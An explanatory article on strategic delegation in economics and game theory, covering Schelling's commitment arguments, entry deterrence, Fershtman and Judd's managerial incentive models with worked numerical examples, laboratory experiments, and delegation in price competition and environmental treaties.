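# Strategic delegation: choosing agents with different goals to gain a commitment advantage

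## Why a delegate with different goals can help

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone with different goals from one's own in order to change how a rival behaves. The principal is the party whose interests are at stake, such as an owner, a voter or a government. The delegate, or agent, decides on the principal's behalf. Economists use the idea to study how firms choose and pay their managers, and political scientists apply it to negotiators and to leaders in a crisis. It is part of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

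The argument goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who remarked in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents" (Schelling, 1980). His examples were extortionists who employ sadists to collect their money and governments that conspicuously give authority to a military commander whose motives are known. An opponent may doubt that the extortionist or the government would carry out a threat once it had failed to work, but has less reason to doubt that the sadist or the commander would. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling found the same reasoning in proposals to let American theatre commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority, which were partly meant to bring in military boldness. Leaders who cultivate a reputation for irrationality rely on a similar effect without appointing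 anyone.

The delegate does not have to be irrational for the argument to hold. In another of Schelling's examples, an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private driver who settles an accident out of court. The company has more to lose by backing down, because it will have to deal with later accidents and has a reputation to keep up. Schelling's debt collector example works differently. A firm that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency puts itself out of reach of the debtors' pleas and threats. The gain comes from changing who can talk to whom, regardless of the agency's temperament.

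### Gaining by giving up options

All these cases involve commitment, a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others expect a certain behaviour. Schelling's example is the sale of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. The seller's best option is to accept $16,000.

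An agent can commit the buyer in the same way as the bet. The buyer might be acting for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this gains nothing by holding out for more. The buyer holds firm because he has no authority to do anything else, and nobody can change his instructions in time. Schelling distinguished this use of a delegate from the use of an agent with incentives of his own, such as the insurance company, which could settle cheaply but prefers not to.

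There are also ways to commit without a delegate. A driver can approach a crossing too fast to stop, or a politician can arrange to look like a coward if he gives in. Reputation often works too. Myerson (2009) explained in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that people who will deal with each other again can make threats and promises credible because going back on them would spoil the relationship. If a delegate wants to carry out a threat for its own sake, the threat is credible without a future relationship, so delegation may be useful even when two parties meet only once.

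### An entry game

A player's best response is the action that serves them best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's plan is a best response to the others' plans, so nobody can gain by changing only their own. Myerson justifies the concept by arguing that the players could not all believe a prediction that is not a Nash equilibrium, since at least one of them would want to depart from it.

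In *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, Vickers (1985) used a small example of market entry to bring Schelling's point into economics. Firm B has a market to itself, and firm A decides whether to enter. If A enters, B either fights, say by starting a price war, or accommodates and shares the market. Entry is profitable for A only if B accommodates. Once A has entered, B earns more by accommodating than by fighting, but B earns the most if A stays out. The profits below, in millions, are invented to fit this example.

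| What happens | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | 0 | 10 |
| A enters, B accommodates | 3 | 5 |
| A enters, B fights | −2 | 2 |

B wants A to believe that it will fight if A enters. If A believed this, A would stay out, and B would lose nothing by planning to fight because it would never have to do so. Neither firm could then do better by changing its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is unconvincing because it depends on a threat in Schelling's sense, an assertion that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes.

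Game theorists rule out such equilibria by reasoning backwards from the last decision. If A has entered, B accommodates, which gives it 5 rather than 2. A can foresee this, so it enters and gets 3 rather than the 0 it would get by staying out. The plans that survive this procedure form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that they are best responses from every point in the game, including points the players do not expect to reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did much to build this theory in the 1960s and 1970s, after Schelling's book appeared, and Myerson traced their interest to Schelling's questions about how people commit themselves.

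Suppose B's owner hands the decision to a manager who cares about B's profit but also enjoys a fight, so that fighting an entrant is worth an extra 4 million to him. If A enters, he compares 5 from accommodating with 2 + 4 = 6 from fighting, and he fights. A foresees this, compares −2 with 0 and stays out, so B earns 10 instead of 5 without a price war. Any extra satisfaction above 3 million, the profit B would lose by fighting, is enough to deter A. The owner could pay this manager up to 5 million more than an ordinary one and still gain.

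### Where the gain comes from

The manager's temper does not help B directly. If A stays out, B earns 10 under either manager. If A enters, B earns 5 under the ordinary manager and 2 under the fighter. More generally, for any given action by the rival, a delegate with different goals can at most match the reply that is best for the principal, which a delegate who shared the principal's goals would choose anyway. The principal can therefore gain only if hiring the delegate leads the rival to act differently.

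The fighter is therefore a bad appointment when A's behaviour will not change. A may have already entered, may not know who runs B, or may be efficient enough to profit even in a price war. In the extreme case, B is a monopolist and has no rivals to influence. Fershtman and Judd (1987) observed in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that, leaving aside risk and hidden information, a monopolist's owner will want the manager to maximise profit.

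The owner often cannot be sure that hiring a fighter will keep A out. Suppose A enters regardless of the manager with probability *p*. B's expected profit with the fighter is then 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*. With an ordinary manager, A would certainly enter and B would earn 5. Leaving aside the fighter's salary, hiring him raises B's expected profit only if *p* is below 5/8. That threshold is lower if the price war is more destructive or the monopoly is less valuable.

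Schelling's own numerical game has a delegate who is not belligerent. Column first chooses I or II. Row then replies with i or ii, unless he has surrendered that choice to a third person with a stake in the result.

| Column's move | Reply | Row gets | Column gets | Third person gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | i | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| I | ii | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| II | i | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| II | ii | 1 | 5 | 0 |

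If Row makes the reply himself, he answers I with i and II with ii. Column then gets 3 from I and 5 from II, so Column plays II and Row gets 1. The third person would answer i in either case, because he gets 2 rather than 1 if Column plays I, and 1 rather than 0 if Column plays II. Against him, Column gets 3 from I and only 2 from II, so Column plays I and Row gets 5. Even if Row has to pay the third person's 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3 instead of the 1 he would get by replying himself. Schelling's condition is that Row must give up the move irreversibly.

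### The ordinary view of agents

Most of the economics of delegation treats a difference in goals as a problem. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the standard account in *Theory of the Firm*. A principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives him some authority to make decisions. Both look after their own interests, so the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs, as Jensen and Meckling defined them, include what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing his own good conduct, and the "residual loss", which is the harm to the principal from decisions that still differ from the ideal ones. Better incentives and closer supervision can narrow the gap, but they are seldom free.

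By this accounting the fighting manager is a liability. If A enters, the manager's decision to fight costs the owner 3 million, which is a residual loss. The owner accepts this possible loss in advance because the prospect of a fight keeps A out. Jensen and Meckling had no reason to consider this because they were studying the relationship between the owners and managers of a single firm. They held that a manager who owns only part of the firm will fail to maximise its value whether it is a monopoly or faces competition. Strategic delegation adds an outsider who observes the relationship and responds to it.

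A real owner may face both problems. An owner who hires a manager because he enjoys fighting rivals still has to worry that he will slack off or pad his expenses. An outsider who sees a manager putting sales ahead of profit cannot tell from that alone whether the owners have lost control of him or planned it.

### Direction, belief and imitation

Before choosing such a delegate, a principal needs to know in which direction the delegate's goals should differ from their own. The entry game calls for someone more aggressive than the owner, but that is not always the right choice. Fershtman and Judd found that owners want managers who push sales when firms compete on quantity, but managers who hold sales back when firms with differing products compete on price.

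Rivals also have to see the delegate's goals and believe that those goals will determine the decision. If A enters, B's owner would like to overrule the fighting manager and accommodate, because that yields a profit of 5 instead of 2. If A expects her to do that, appointing him does not deter entry.

Both owners can end up worse off if each hires a delegate with different goals. Suppose A's owner hires an empire-builder who values being in the market at 3 million on top of any profit. He would enter even if it meant a price war, since −2 + 3 is better than 0. B's owner would then do best with an ordinary manager, who accommodates and earns her 5 million. But if the two owners hire at the same time, each hoping to be the only one to use such a delegate, A enters and B fights. A loses 2 million and B makes 2 million, whereas with ordinary managers they would have made 3 million and 5 million.

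## Why owners who compete on quantity reward sales

Unlike firm A in the entry game, most rivals are already in the market, and an owner can use her manager's goals to influence how much they produce. In the same 1985 article as the entry game, Vickers showed that an owner can earn more with a manager who cares about how much he sells as well as profit than with one who pursues profit alone. Fershtman and Judd let each owner choose how heavily to weigh profit against sales revenue, and extended the analysis to uncertain demand, uncertain or unequal costs, and more than two firms. In *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Sklivas (1987) found that delegation brings firms that compete on quantity closer to perfect competition, and firms that compete on price closer to collusion.

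### The two-stage model

Two firms sell the same product at a price *p* = *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is their total output, so the price falls as they produce more. Each unit costs *c* to make. In the first stage, both owners choose their managers' incentives at the same time. In the second stage, the managers, who know each other's incentives, choose how much to produce. Economists call this quantity-setting Cournot competition. Fershtman and Judd call the outcome an incentive equilibrium, in which each owner's choice of incentives is a best response to the other's.

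Each owner cares only about profit, but pays her manager to maximise

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

The profit weight α is 1 for a manager who maximises profit, and a lower α means that sales count for more. Fershtman and Judd assume that the owner adjusts the fixed part of the manager's salary until the manager expects to earn just what he could get elsewhere, so α affects his decisions but not his cost to the firm.

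A firm that produces *q* units makes a profit of (*p* − *c*)*q* and has sales revenue of *pq*. The manager's goal is therefore

α(*p* − *c*)*q* + (1 − α)*pq* = (*p* − α*c*)*q*.

This is the profit of a firm whose unit cost is α*c* instead of *c*. If the true cost is 40 and α is 0.7, the manager acts as if each unit cost 28. He counts all of the revenue from an extra unit but only part of its cost, so for any given output by the rival, he produces more than the owner would.

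Firm 1's manager chooses the output

*q*₁ = (*a* − α₁*c*)/2*b* − *q*₂/2.

He produces half a unit less for every extra unit that he expects from firm 2, and firm 2's manager responds to him in the same way. Outputs are therefore strategic substitutes, which means that more by one side makes the other want to do less. When firm 1's owner lowers α₁, her manager wants to produce more at every level of *q*₂. Firm 2's manager knows this and cuts back. Once both managers have adjusted, firm 1 produces

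*q*₁ = (*a* − 2α₁*c* + α₂*c*)/3*b*,

and the same formula with the subscripts exchanged gives firm 2's output.

By setting α₁, firm 1's owner can pick whichever of firm 2's responses suits her best. This makes her a Stackelberg leader towards firm 2's manager: she moves first, he observes her move, and she takes his response into account. Her most profitable choice is

α₁ = 3/2 − *a*/(4*c*) − α₂/4.

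If firm 2's manager simply maximises profit, so that α₂ = 1, this becomes 1 − (*a* − *c*)/(4*c*). Firm 1 then produces exactly what it would if it could announce its output first and stick to it. If both owners choose their incentives in this way, each sets

α = 1 − (*a* − *c*)/(5*c*).

Any firm that can sell at a profit has *a* greater than *c*, so α is below 1 and both owners reward sales. The slope *b* does not appear in the formula because the size of the market does not affect the choice. When costs are so low that *a* is more than six times *c*, α is negative and the owner penalises profit. Telling a manager to ignore production costs that are already close to zero would hardly make him expand, so the owner has to make extra costs attractive to him.

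### A worked example

Suppose *a* = 100, *b* = 1 and *c* = 40.

| Managers' incentives | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit (α = 1) | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Only firm 1 rewards sales (α = 0.625) | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both reward sales (α = 0.7) | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

If firm 2 did not react, raising firm 1's output from 20 to 30 would lower the price to 50 and firm 1's profit from 400 to 300. But firm 2's manager responds by cutting output from 20 to 15, which raises the price to 55 and firm 1's profit to 450.

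If firm 1 sets α = 0.625, firm 2's owner does best by setting her own α at about 0.72, which raises her profit from 225 to 253 and cuts firm 1's to 295. Firm 1's owner would then want to adjust her manager's incentives slightly, and the adjustments settle at α = 0.7 for both firms. Each owner now commits before the other's manager chooses output, and neither manager has much room to cut output in response.

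The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither made it. The dilemma is easiest to see if they can choose only between α = 1 and α = 0.7. An owner whose rival chooses 1 earns 448 by choosing 0.7 and 400 by choosing 1. If the rival chooses 0.7, she earns 288 by doing the same and 256 by choosing 1. Both therefore choose 0.7 and earn 288 instead of 400. Each owner rewards sales even if she is certain that the other will too. In the entry game, by contrast, the two owners did badly because each hoped to be the only one with an unusual manager.

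Consumers gain when both owners reward sales, because they buy 48 units at 52 instead of 40 units at 60. Their surplus, the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay, rises from 800 to 1,152. This gain of 352 exceeds the owners' combined loss of 224. If the owners agreed to stop rewarding sales, they would recover their lost profits at their customers' expense.

Rewarding sales also improves efficiency when one firm has lower costs than the other, because the lower-cost firm gives its manager a stronger incentive to sell and so makes a larger share of the output. Suppose firm 1's cost falls to 30 while firm 2's stays at 40. If both managers maximise profit, firm 1 makes about 62% of the total output. With the incentives that Fershtman and Judd derive for this case, α is 0.4 at firm 1 and 0.8 at firm 2, and firm 1's share is about 69%.

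The dilemma depends on owners setting their managers' incentives by themselves. Fanti, Gori and Sodini (2017) found that when managers bargain with owners over the sales bonus, sales incentives may not emerge, and the dilemma then disappears. Fershtman and Judd also assumed that firms compete only once. Owners who expect to face each other for years might reward sales less for fear of retaliation, but Fershtman and Judd left this possibility aside because repeated games have so many equilibria.

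### Monopolists and crowded markets

For *n* firms with the same cost, the profit weight in the incentive equilibrium is

α = 1 − (*n* − 1)(*a* − *c*)/((*n*² + 1)*c*).

With two firms, this is the earlier formula. In the worked example, it gives the following values.

| Number of firms | Profit weight α | Price if managers maximise profit | Price in the incentive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
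| 2 | 0.70 | 60 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 55 | 46 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 50 | 42.3 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 45.5 | 40.6 |

A monopolist's owner has no rival to influence and so sets α at 1. The distortion is largest with two or three firms and shrinks as the number of firms grows. When there are many firms, the price is already close to cost, so a firm gains little from the sales its rivals give up. Fershtman and Judd compare this with the textbook theory of perfect competition, in which a firm that departs from its most profitable output makes a loss. Owners should therefore reward sales in markets with a few large firms, but not in monopolies or in markets with very many sellers.

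Rewarding sales lowers prices substantially while the incentives last. The algebra implies that *n* firms with these incentives charge the same price as *n*² firms whose managers maximise profit. For example, two firms that reward sales charge the same price as four that reward only profit, and three charge the same as nine.

### Uncertain costs and uncertain demand

In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners write the contracts before they know the exact market conditions, and managers learn them before choosing output. Uncertainty about costs leads owners to reward sales less. Suppose each firm's cost in the worked example is equally likely to be 30 or 50, instead of certain to be 40. The equilibrium α rises from 0.7 to about 0.74 if the two firms' costs are independent, and to about 0.73 if they are always equal.

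This is because a single α cannot suit every level of cost. If both firms knew that cost would be 30, their owners would choose an α of 0.53, and if they knew it would be 50, 0.8. A manager with α = 0.7 ignores 15 of a cost of 50 but only 9 of a cost of 30, so his incentive to expand is strongest when extra sales are least profitable. Shared shocks, such as a change in the price of a common raw material, reduce the distortion less than shocks that hit one firm alone. The wording of Fershtman and Judd's theorem gives correlation the opposite effect, but their formula and abstract support this reading.

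Without uncertainty about demand, owners could use a much simpler contract. Suppose everyone knows that *a* is 100. Firm 1's owner can then require her manager to produce exactly 20 units. Because that manager can no longer cut output in response to an aggressive rival, firm 2's owner does best to fix her own firm's output at 20 too. Both firms earn 400, as they would without delegation. It is still an equilibrium for both owners to reward sales, because an owner who faces a manager with α = 0.7 cannot do better than to have her own manager produce 24. But Fershtman and Judd accept that owners with equal costs would probably settle on the fixed outputs, which are better for both.

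Now suppose that *a* is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If both contracts fix output at 20, each firm earns nothing when demand is weak and 800 when it is strong, an average of 400. If one owner instead lets her manager maximise profit while her rival's output stays at 20, he produces 10 units when demand is weak and 30 when it is strong. The firm then earns 100 or 900, an average of 500, so she will want to give him that freedom. But a manager who is free to respond to demand will also respond to the other manager's incentives. The other owner can therefore gain by rewarding sales, and the owners face the same dilemma as before.

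This defence works only if demand varies enough to make a fixed output costly and owners cannot specify a different output for each state of demand. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners see only profit and sales figures at the end of the period. This describes most shareholders fairly well, but it is less accurate for an owner who works alongside the manager. Fershtman and Judd regard the restriction of incentives to simple weighted sums of profit and sales as a major weakness of their analysis, but they reply that the main result also holds in a companion model in which managers can shirk and know things that owners do not.

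### The model in the laboratory

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the theory on 72 students in Berlin, each of whom played an owner or a manager throughout. The price was 60 minus total output and production cost nothing, so the difference between *a* and *c* was 60, as in the worked example. Because managers had no costs to discount, α would have had no effect. Owners instead chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus based on 12 for every unit sold. The bonus has the same effect on output as α = 0.7 in the worked example, where the manager treats a cost of 40 as 28.

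Managers could produce 16, 20, 24 or 28 units, the outputs that the theory predicts for the various combinations of contracts. The students saw payoff tables instead of formulas. In each of 15 "years", the owners chose contracts, all four people in the market learned the choices, and the managers then set output. In one version, the same two firms met throughout and the managers set output four times a year. In another, each firm met a randomly chosen rival every year. Owners failed to behave as predicted in both versions, so Huck and colleagues added one with a new rival and only one output decision each year, to give the theory its best chance.

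Owners rarely offered the sales bonus in any version. The table compares their choices with the theory and lists the average profits from Huck and colleagues' working paper, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000).

| | Theory | Same rival, four decisions a year | New rival, four decisions a year | New rival, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of owners' choices with a sales bonus | 100% | 17.8% | 16.1% | 26.7% |
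| Owner's profit if neither offers it | 400 | 416 | 414 | 358 |
| Owner's profit if only she offers it | 450 | 293 | 332 | 343 |
| Owner's profit if only her rival offers it | 260 | 272 | 295 | 259 |
| Owner's profit if both offer it | 290 | 253 | 265 | 238 |

According to the theory, an owner should offer the bonus whatever her rival does, but given the profits that owners actually made, she should never offer it. When owners faced the same rival throughout, an owner who was the only one to offer the bonus earned 293 on average, compared with 416 each when neither offered it. The figures for markets where both offered it are less reliable, since this happened only 13 times in the whole experiment, but they don't affect the comparison between 293 and 416.

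The managers' behavior explains the difference. When both had the same contract, their total output was fairly close to the prediction. When only one had the sales bonus, the other was predicted to produce 16 units but produced between 20.6 and 23 on average. The manager with the bonus also produced less than the predicted 28. Because the rival did not cut output as predicted, the owner who offered the bonus got the lower price without the extra market share that was meant to make up for it.

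The managers also earned less by holding firm. According to the working paper's payoff tables, if a manager on the plain contract produces 16 units when his rival produces 28, he earns 33 points and his rival earns 67. Producing 24 instead lowers his own earnings by 7 points, to 26, and his rival's by 29, to 38. Huck and colleagues interpret such choices as punishment for aggression, and suggest that people dislike earning less than someone in a similar position.

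They also considered whether the owners were cooperating, as people often do in prisoner's dilemmas. This may explain why so many chose the profit contract at the start. But cooperation usually declines as such experiments go on, whereas the profit contract became more common in both versions with four decisions a year. In the one with a new rival each year, no owner offered the bonus in the last five years. The owners seem to have learned that the bonus did not pay. Huck and colleagues suggested that the theory might hold better for firms with unequal costs, since managers who expect unequal earnings may be less inclined to punish.

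Owners behaved differently when they had more contracts to choose from. Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, recruited 144 students in Castellón, Spain, for a market with *a* = 1,000 and *c* = 200. An owner could weigh profit against revenue, as in Fershtman and Judd's model, or against her lead over the rival. The second option is a form of relative performance evaluation, pay that rises with a firm's own results and falls with its rivals'. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, had earlier analysed contracts that depend on a rival's profit. Owners could set the weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, managers could choose any whole number of units up to 500, and firms met a randomly chosen rival in each of 50 periods.

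The theory predicts that owners will prefer relative performance contracts. If both use them, each firm earns 60,000, compared with 51,200 if both reward revenue and about 71,100 if both managers maximise profit. A manager paid to beat the rival cuts output less when the rival expands, so the other owner gains less from having an aggressive manager and competition is milder. Owners chose relative performance in 72.1% of cases and revenue incentives in 27.9%. The share using relative performance rose from below 40% in the first period to nearly 90% in the last. Only 4% to 6% of contracts rewarded the firm's own profit alone.

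This percentage is not really comparable with the one from Berlin, although at first sight it reverses that result. Owners in Berlin had two contracts, one of which was plain profit maximisation. In Castellón, plain profit maximisation was only the last of 101 possible weights, so an owner choosing at random would seldom have picked it. The weights owners chose support the theory less well than the near absence of pure profit contracts does. When both firms rewarded revenue, the predicted α was 0.2, but the average was 0.58 or 0.61, depending on whether owners had to commit to the type of contract before setting the weight. The average weight in relative performance contracts was a little under 0.5, below the predicted 0.67. Contrary to the theory, neither average changed much with the type of contract the rival used.

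Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues suggest that owners who rewarded revenue held back to avoid a ruinous fight. This would explain why their α was too high, but not why owners who used relative performance made their managers more aggressive than predicted. A tendency to choose near the middle of the range would explain both. Inexperience may also have contributed. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues cite an experiment by Du and colleagues (2013), with one profit-seeking firm and one that served social welfare, in which the results supported the theory only when owners had first practised with robot managers.

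As the theory predicts, the managers in Castellón produced less when their own pay depended more on their firm's profit. But they generally produced more than predicted, by a little over 10% when both firms used relative performance contracts. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), an earlier account of the experiment, reported that output did not respond to the contract terms. It proposed fairness as the missing factor, since managers may resent both a small share of the profit and a contract that sets them too fiercely against each other. The theory leaves out such resentment because it assumes that managers accept any contract that pays as much as they could earn elsewhere.

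## When a softer delegate is the better choice

An owner whose firm competes on quantity rewards her manager for sales because the rival's manager cuts output when he expects hers to increase it. When firms compete on price, a manager who expects his rival to cut prices will usually want to cut his own. An aggressive manager then provokes the price cuts the owner most wants to avoid, so she does better with one who is slow to undercut.

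### Substitutes, complements and the sign rule

Outputs in the quantity game are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm produces more, the other wants to produce less. Actions are strategic complements if more by one side makes the other want to do more, as when a higher price at one firm encourages the other to charge more too. Best-response curves slope down for strategic substitutes and up for strategic complements. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) defines the terms by the effect of aggressive play, meaning a lower price or a higher output. Actions are strategic substitutes if aggressive play by one firm reduces its competitors' marginal profit from playing aggressively, and strategic complements if it increases that profit. Products that shoppers see as substitutes can still have prices that are strategic complements, as two brands of cola usually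 do.

The slope helps to determine which delegate to choose. Suppose the principal's payoff *V* depends on her own side's action *x*₁ and the rival's action *x*₂, and the rival's best response is *R*(*x*₁). If her side does slightly more, her payoff changes at the rate

∂*V*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*V*/∂*x*₂) × *R*′(*x*₁).

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect, with the rival's action held fixed. The product after it is the effect of the rival's reaction. A delegate who shares the principal's goals takes the rival's action as given, so he stops where the direct effect is zero, and only the reaction effect is left. If it is positive, the principal gains from a delegate who does slightly more than she would, and if it is negative, from one who does slightly less. The sign rule is that the principal should shift the delegate's goals in the direction that makes the rival's reaction help her.

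| More by the rival | Rival's reaction to more by the principal's side | Choose a delegate who does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurts the principal | Does less | More | Output of competing products |
| Hurts the principal | Does more | Less | Advertising that rivals match |
| Helps the principal | Does more | More | Prices of competing products |
| Helps the principal | Does less | Less | Contributions to a shared project |

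In the price example, doing "more" means charging a higher price, which makes the manager softer towards the rival. Fershtman and Judd stated the rule generally and used advertising to illustrate the opposite of the case in the table. If a firm's advertising leads its rivals to advertise less, the owner should reward advertising or hire people known to be keen on it. Bagwell and Wolinsky (2002), in *Game Theory and Industrial Organization*, derived the same reaction effect for any durable decision that rivals observe before they compete, such as building a factory.

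*The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) sorts such commitments by whether they make a firm tougher or softer and whether its rivals respond to toughness by competing less or more aggressively. A "top dog" invests heavily to be tough, and a "puppy dog" stays small to avoid provoking rivals. A "fat cat" invests heavily because this makes it soft, like a firm with so many captive customers that it is reluctant to cut prices. A firm with a "lean and hungry look" avoids investment that would make it soft. An owner who rewards her manager for sales when firms compete on quantity is a top dog, and one who restrains her manager when firms compete on price is a puppy dog.

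The slope of the rival's reaction curve matters only if the rival will stay in the market. A firm that can keep an entrant out wants to make entry unprofitable, and a tough manager does this whether the two firms would have competed on price or quantity. The fighting manager in the entry game may therefore be a good choice for deterring entry but a bad one once the rival has entered.

### A worked example with prices

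In Fershtman and Judd's price model, two firms sell differing products. Suppose firm 1 sells

*q*₁ = 100 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂

units, firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the subscripts exchanged, and each unit costs 20 to make. If firm 1 raises its price by 1, it loses two units of sales, and firm 2 gains one. The managers' goals again combine profit and sales revenue, so firm 1's manager acts as if each unit cost 20α₁. His best response is

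*p*₁ = 25 + 10α₁ + *p*₂/4.

Firm 1's delegate matches a quarter of any price increase that he expects from firm 2. A higher α₁ makes him charge more whatever firm 2 does. If α₁ is above 1, his pay falls as sales revenue rises for any given profit, and he behaves as if production cost more than it does.

Firm 1's manager ignores his rival's reaction and assumes that raising his price by 1 will lose two units. The owner knows that firm 2's manager will respond by raising his own price by 0.25, which brings back 0.25 units, so the real loss is 1.75. She therefore wants a higher price than a profit-maximising manager would set. If firm 2's manager maximises profit, her best price is 48.57, and she can get it by setting α₁ at about 1.18. When both owners reason this way, each sets α at 13/11, also about 1.18.

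| Managers' incentives | Prices of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit (α = 1) | 46.67 and 46.67 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| Only firm 1 penalises sales (α = 1.18) | 48.61 and 47.15 | 1,429 | 1,474 |
| Both penalise sales (α = 1.18) | 49.09 and 49.09 | 1,481 | 1,481 |

If firm 2 had kept its price at 46.67, hiring a softer manager would have reduced the profit of firm 1's owner to about 1,416. Because firm 2 raises its price slightly, she instead gains about 7, but firm 2 gains 52 without changing its own manager's contract. An owner therefore has only a weak incentive to soften her manager, even though the two owners together gain 59. If the unusual contract cost her more than about 7 to arrange, she would do better to leave it to her rival.

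With strategic complements, each owner gives her delegate goals that also benefit the rival, because the rival will respond in kind. Two similar firms therefore both gain when both delegate. They both lose with strategic substitutes, because each owner gives her delegate goals that hurt the rival in order to make it give way. Firms that differ may avoid this loss. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, found that a firm with a better product can profit from mutual delegation even in a quantity market, if its quality advantage is large enough and the products are close substitutes.

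Customers lose more than twice what the owners gain. They pay higher prices and buy about 51 units from each firm instead of 53, so their surplus falls by about 253, while the two owners together gain 118. Prices are still well below 60, the price at which two colluding owners would earn 1,600 each.

Fershtman and Judd's general formula shows what determines the distortion. If firm 1 sells *A* − *Bp*₁ + *Dp*₂ units, firm 2's demand has the same form, and each unit costs *c*, then

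α = 1 + *D*²(2*B* + *D*)(*A* − (*B* − *D*)*c*) / (*Bc*(8*B*³ − 4*BD*² − *D*³)).

If *D* is zero, neither firm's price affects the other's sales, and both owners tell their managers to maximise profit.

Owners in this price market also have less reason to abandon strategic contracts. In a quantity market with predictable demand, both owners would prefer contracts that fix output. In the price market, they earn more with strategic incentives than with contracts that fix prices at 46.67, and Fershtman and Judd concluded that their theory may be more relevant there. Managers might also keep prices up without help from the owners. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, found that subjects in repeated two-player games cooperated significantly more when their actions were strategic complements. The subjects played for themselves,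 so the experiment does not test delegation, but it suggests that owners in price markets may have less to gain from delegation than the model implies.

### Pay tied to the rival's profit

The result also depends on what owners can write into a contract. Miller and Pazgal let each owner tell her manager to maximise the firm's own profit plus θ times the rival's profit. A positive θ makes him reluctant to take the rival's customers, and a negative θ gives him a reason to harm the rival. Each cell in the table gives the price and each firm's profit under either this contract or the sales contract, using the demand and costs above.

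| Contract | Managers set prices | Managers set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 46.67; 1,422 | 52; 1,536 |
| Own profit and sales revenue | 49.09; 1,481 (α = 1.18) | 49.47; 1,489 (α = 0.79) |
| Own profit and rival's profit | 50; 1,500 (θ = 1/3) | 50; 1,500 (θ = −1/5) |

Without delegation, price competition is fiercer than quantity competition. A manager who expects the rival's price to stay put can win many customers by undercutting it. If he expects the rival's output to stay put, he must assume the rival will cut its price as far as needed to sell that output, so he has less to gain. Miller and Pazgal found that contracts based on the rival's profit remove this difference. Owners soften managers who compete on price and toughen those who compete on quantity until the price is 50 in both cases.

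The sales contract brings the outcomes close together in this example but does not make them equal. Changing α moves the manager's best-response line up or down without changing its slope, while changing θ tilts the line, which lets the owner choose how strongly her manager reacts to the rival. Miller and Pazgal showed that the equivalence extends to more general demand and contracts, as long as owners can induce the same behaviour from managers who set prices as from managers who set quantities.

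An owner still has to know whether her rival sets a price or a quantity, because that determines whether θ should be positive or negative. Which of the two her own firm sets doesn't affect the sign. If firm 1 sets a price and firm 2 sets a quantity, firm 1's owner wants an aggressive manager and firm 2's owner wants a soft one, and the final price is still 50.

In *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, Delbono and Lambertini (2020) pointed out that a positive θ works like partial collusion, although the owners need no agreement. They also found that a positive θ keeps profits above zero even when the products become identical, whereas with sales contracts competition would push the price down to cost. They urged competition authorities to watch for such contracts. Fershtman and Judd had left contracts of this kind out of their model partly because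 rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit might be illegal.

### Electing a less green negotiator

Voters who choose a government to negotiate an environmental treaty can face the same temptation as owners. Suppose two countries suffer equally from each other's emissions. Cutting its emissions by *y* units costs a country *y*²/2, and each unit cut in either country is worth 14 to the median voter in both, the voter in the middle of the range of opinion, whose choice decides a majority vote.

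Without a treaty, each country cuts emissions until the next unit would cost more than 14. Each cuts 14 units, and each median voter gets 14 × 28 − 98 = 294. If negotiators who share the voters' values sign a treaty, they count the benefit to both countries and agree to cut 28 units each, which gives each median voter 392.

Now suppose country 1 elects a politician who values a unit at only 5.6. The negotiators agree on the cuts that maximise their combined benefit, as they see it, and use a side payment to split the gains from the treaty equally. If the talks failed, country 1's politician would cut only 5.6 units and would not much mind the extra pollution, so country 2's negotiator has more to lose. They agree on cuts of 19.6 units each, and country 2 pays country 1 about 123. Country 1's median voter gets 480 instead of 392, although emissions fall by less than she would like.

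Country 2's voters have the same incentive. In equilibrium both countries elect politicians who value a unit at 8, the treaty requires cuts of 16 units, and neither country pays the other. Each median voter gets 320, so they gain only 26 from having a treaty, instead of 98.

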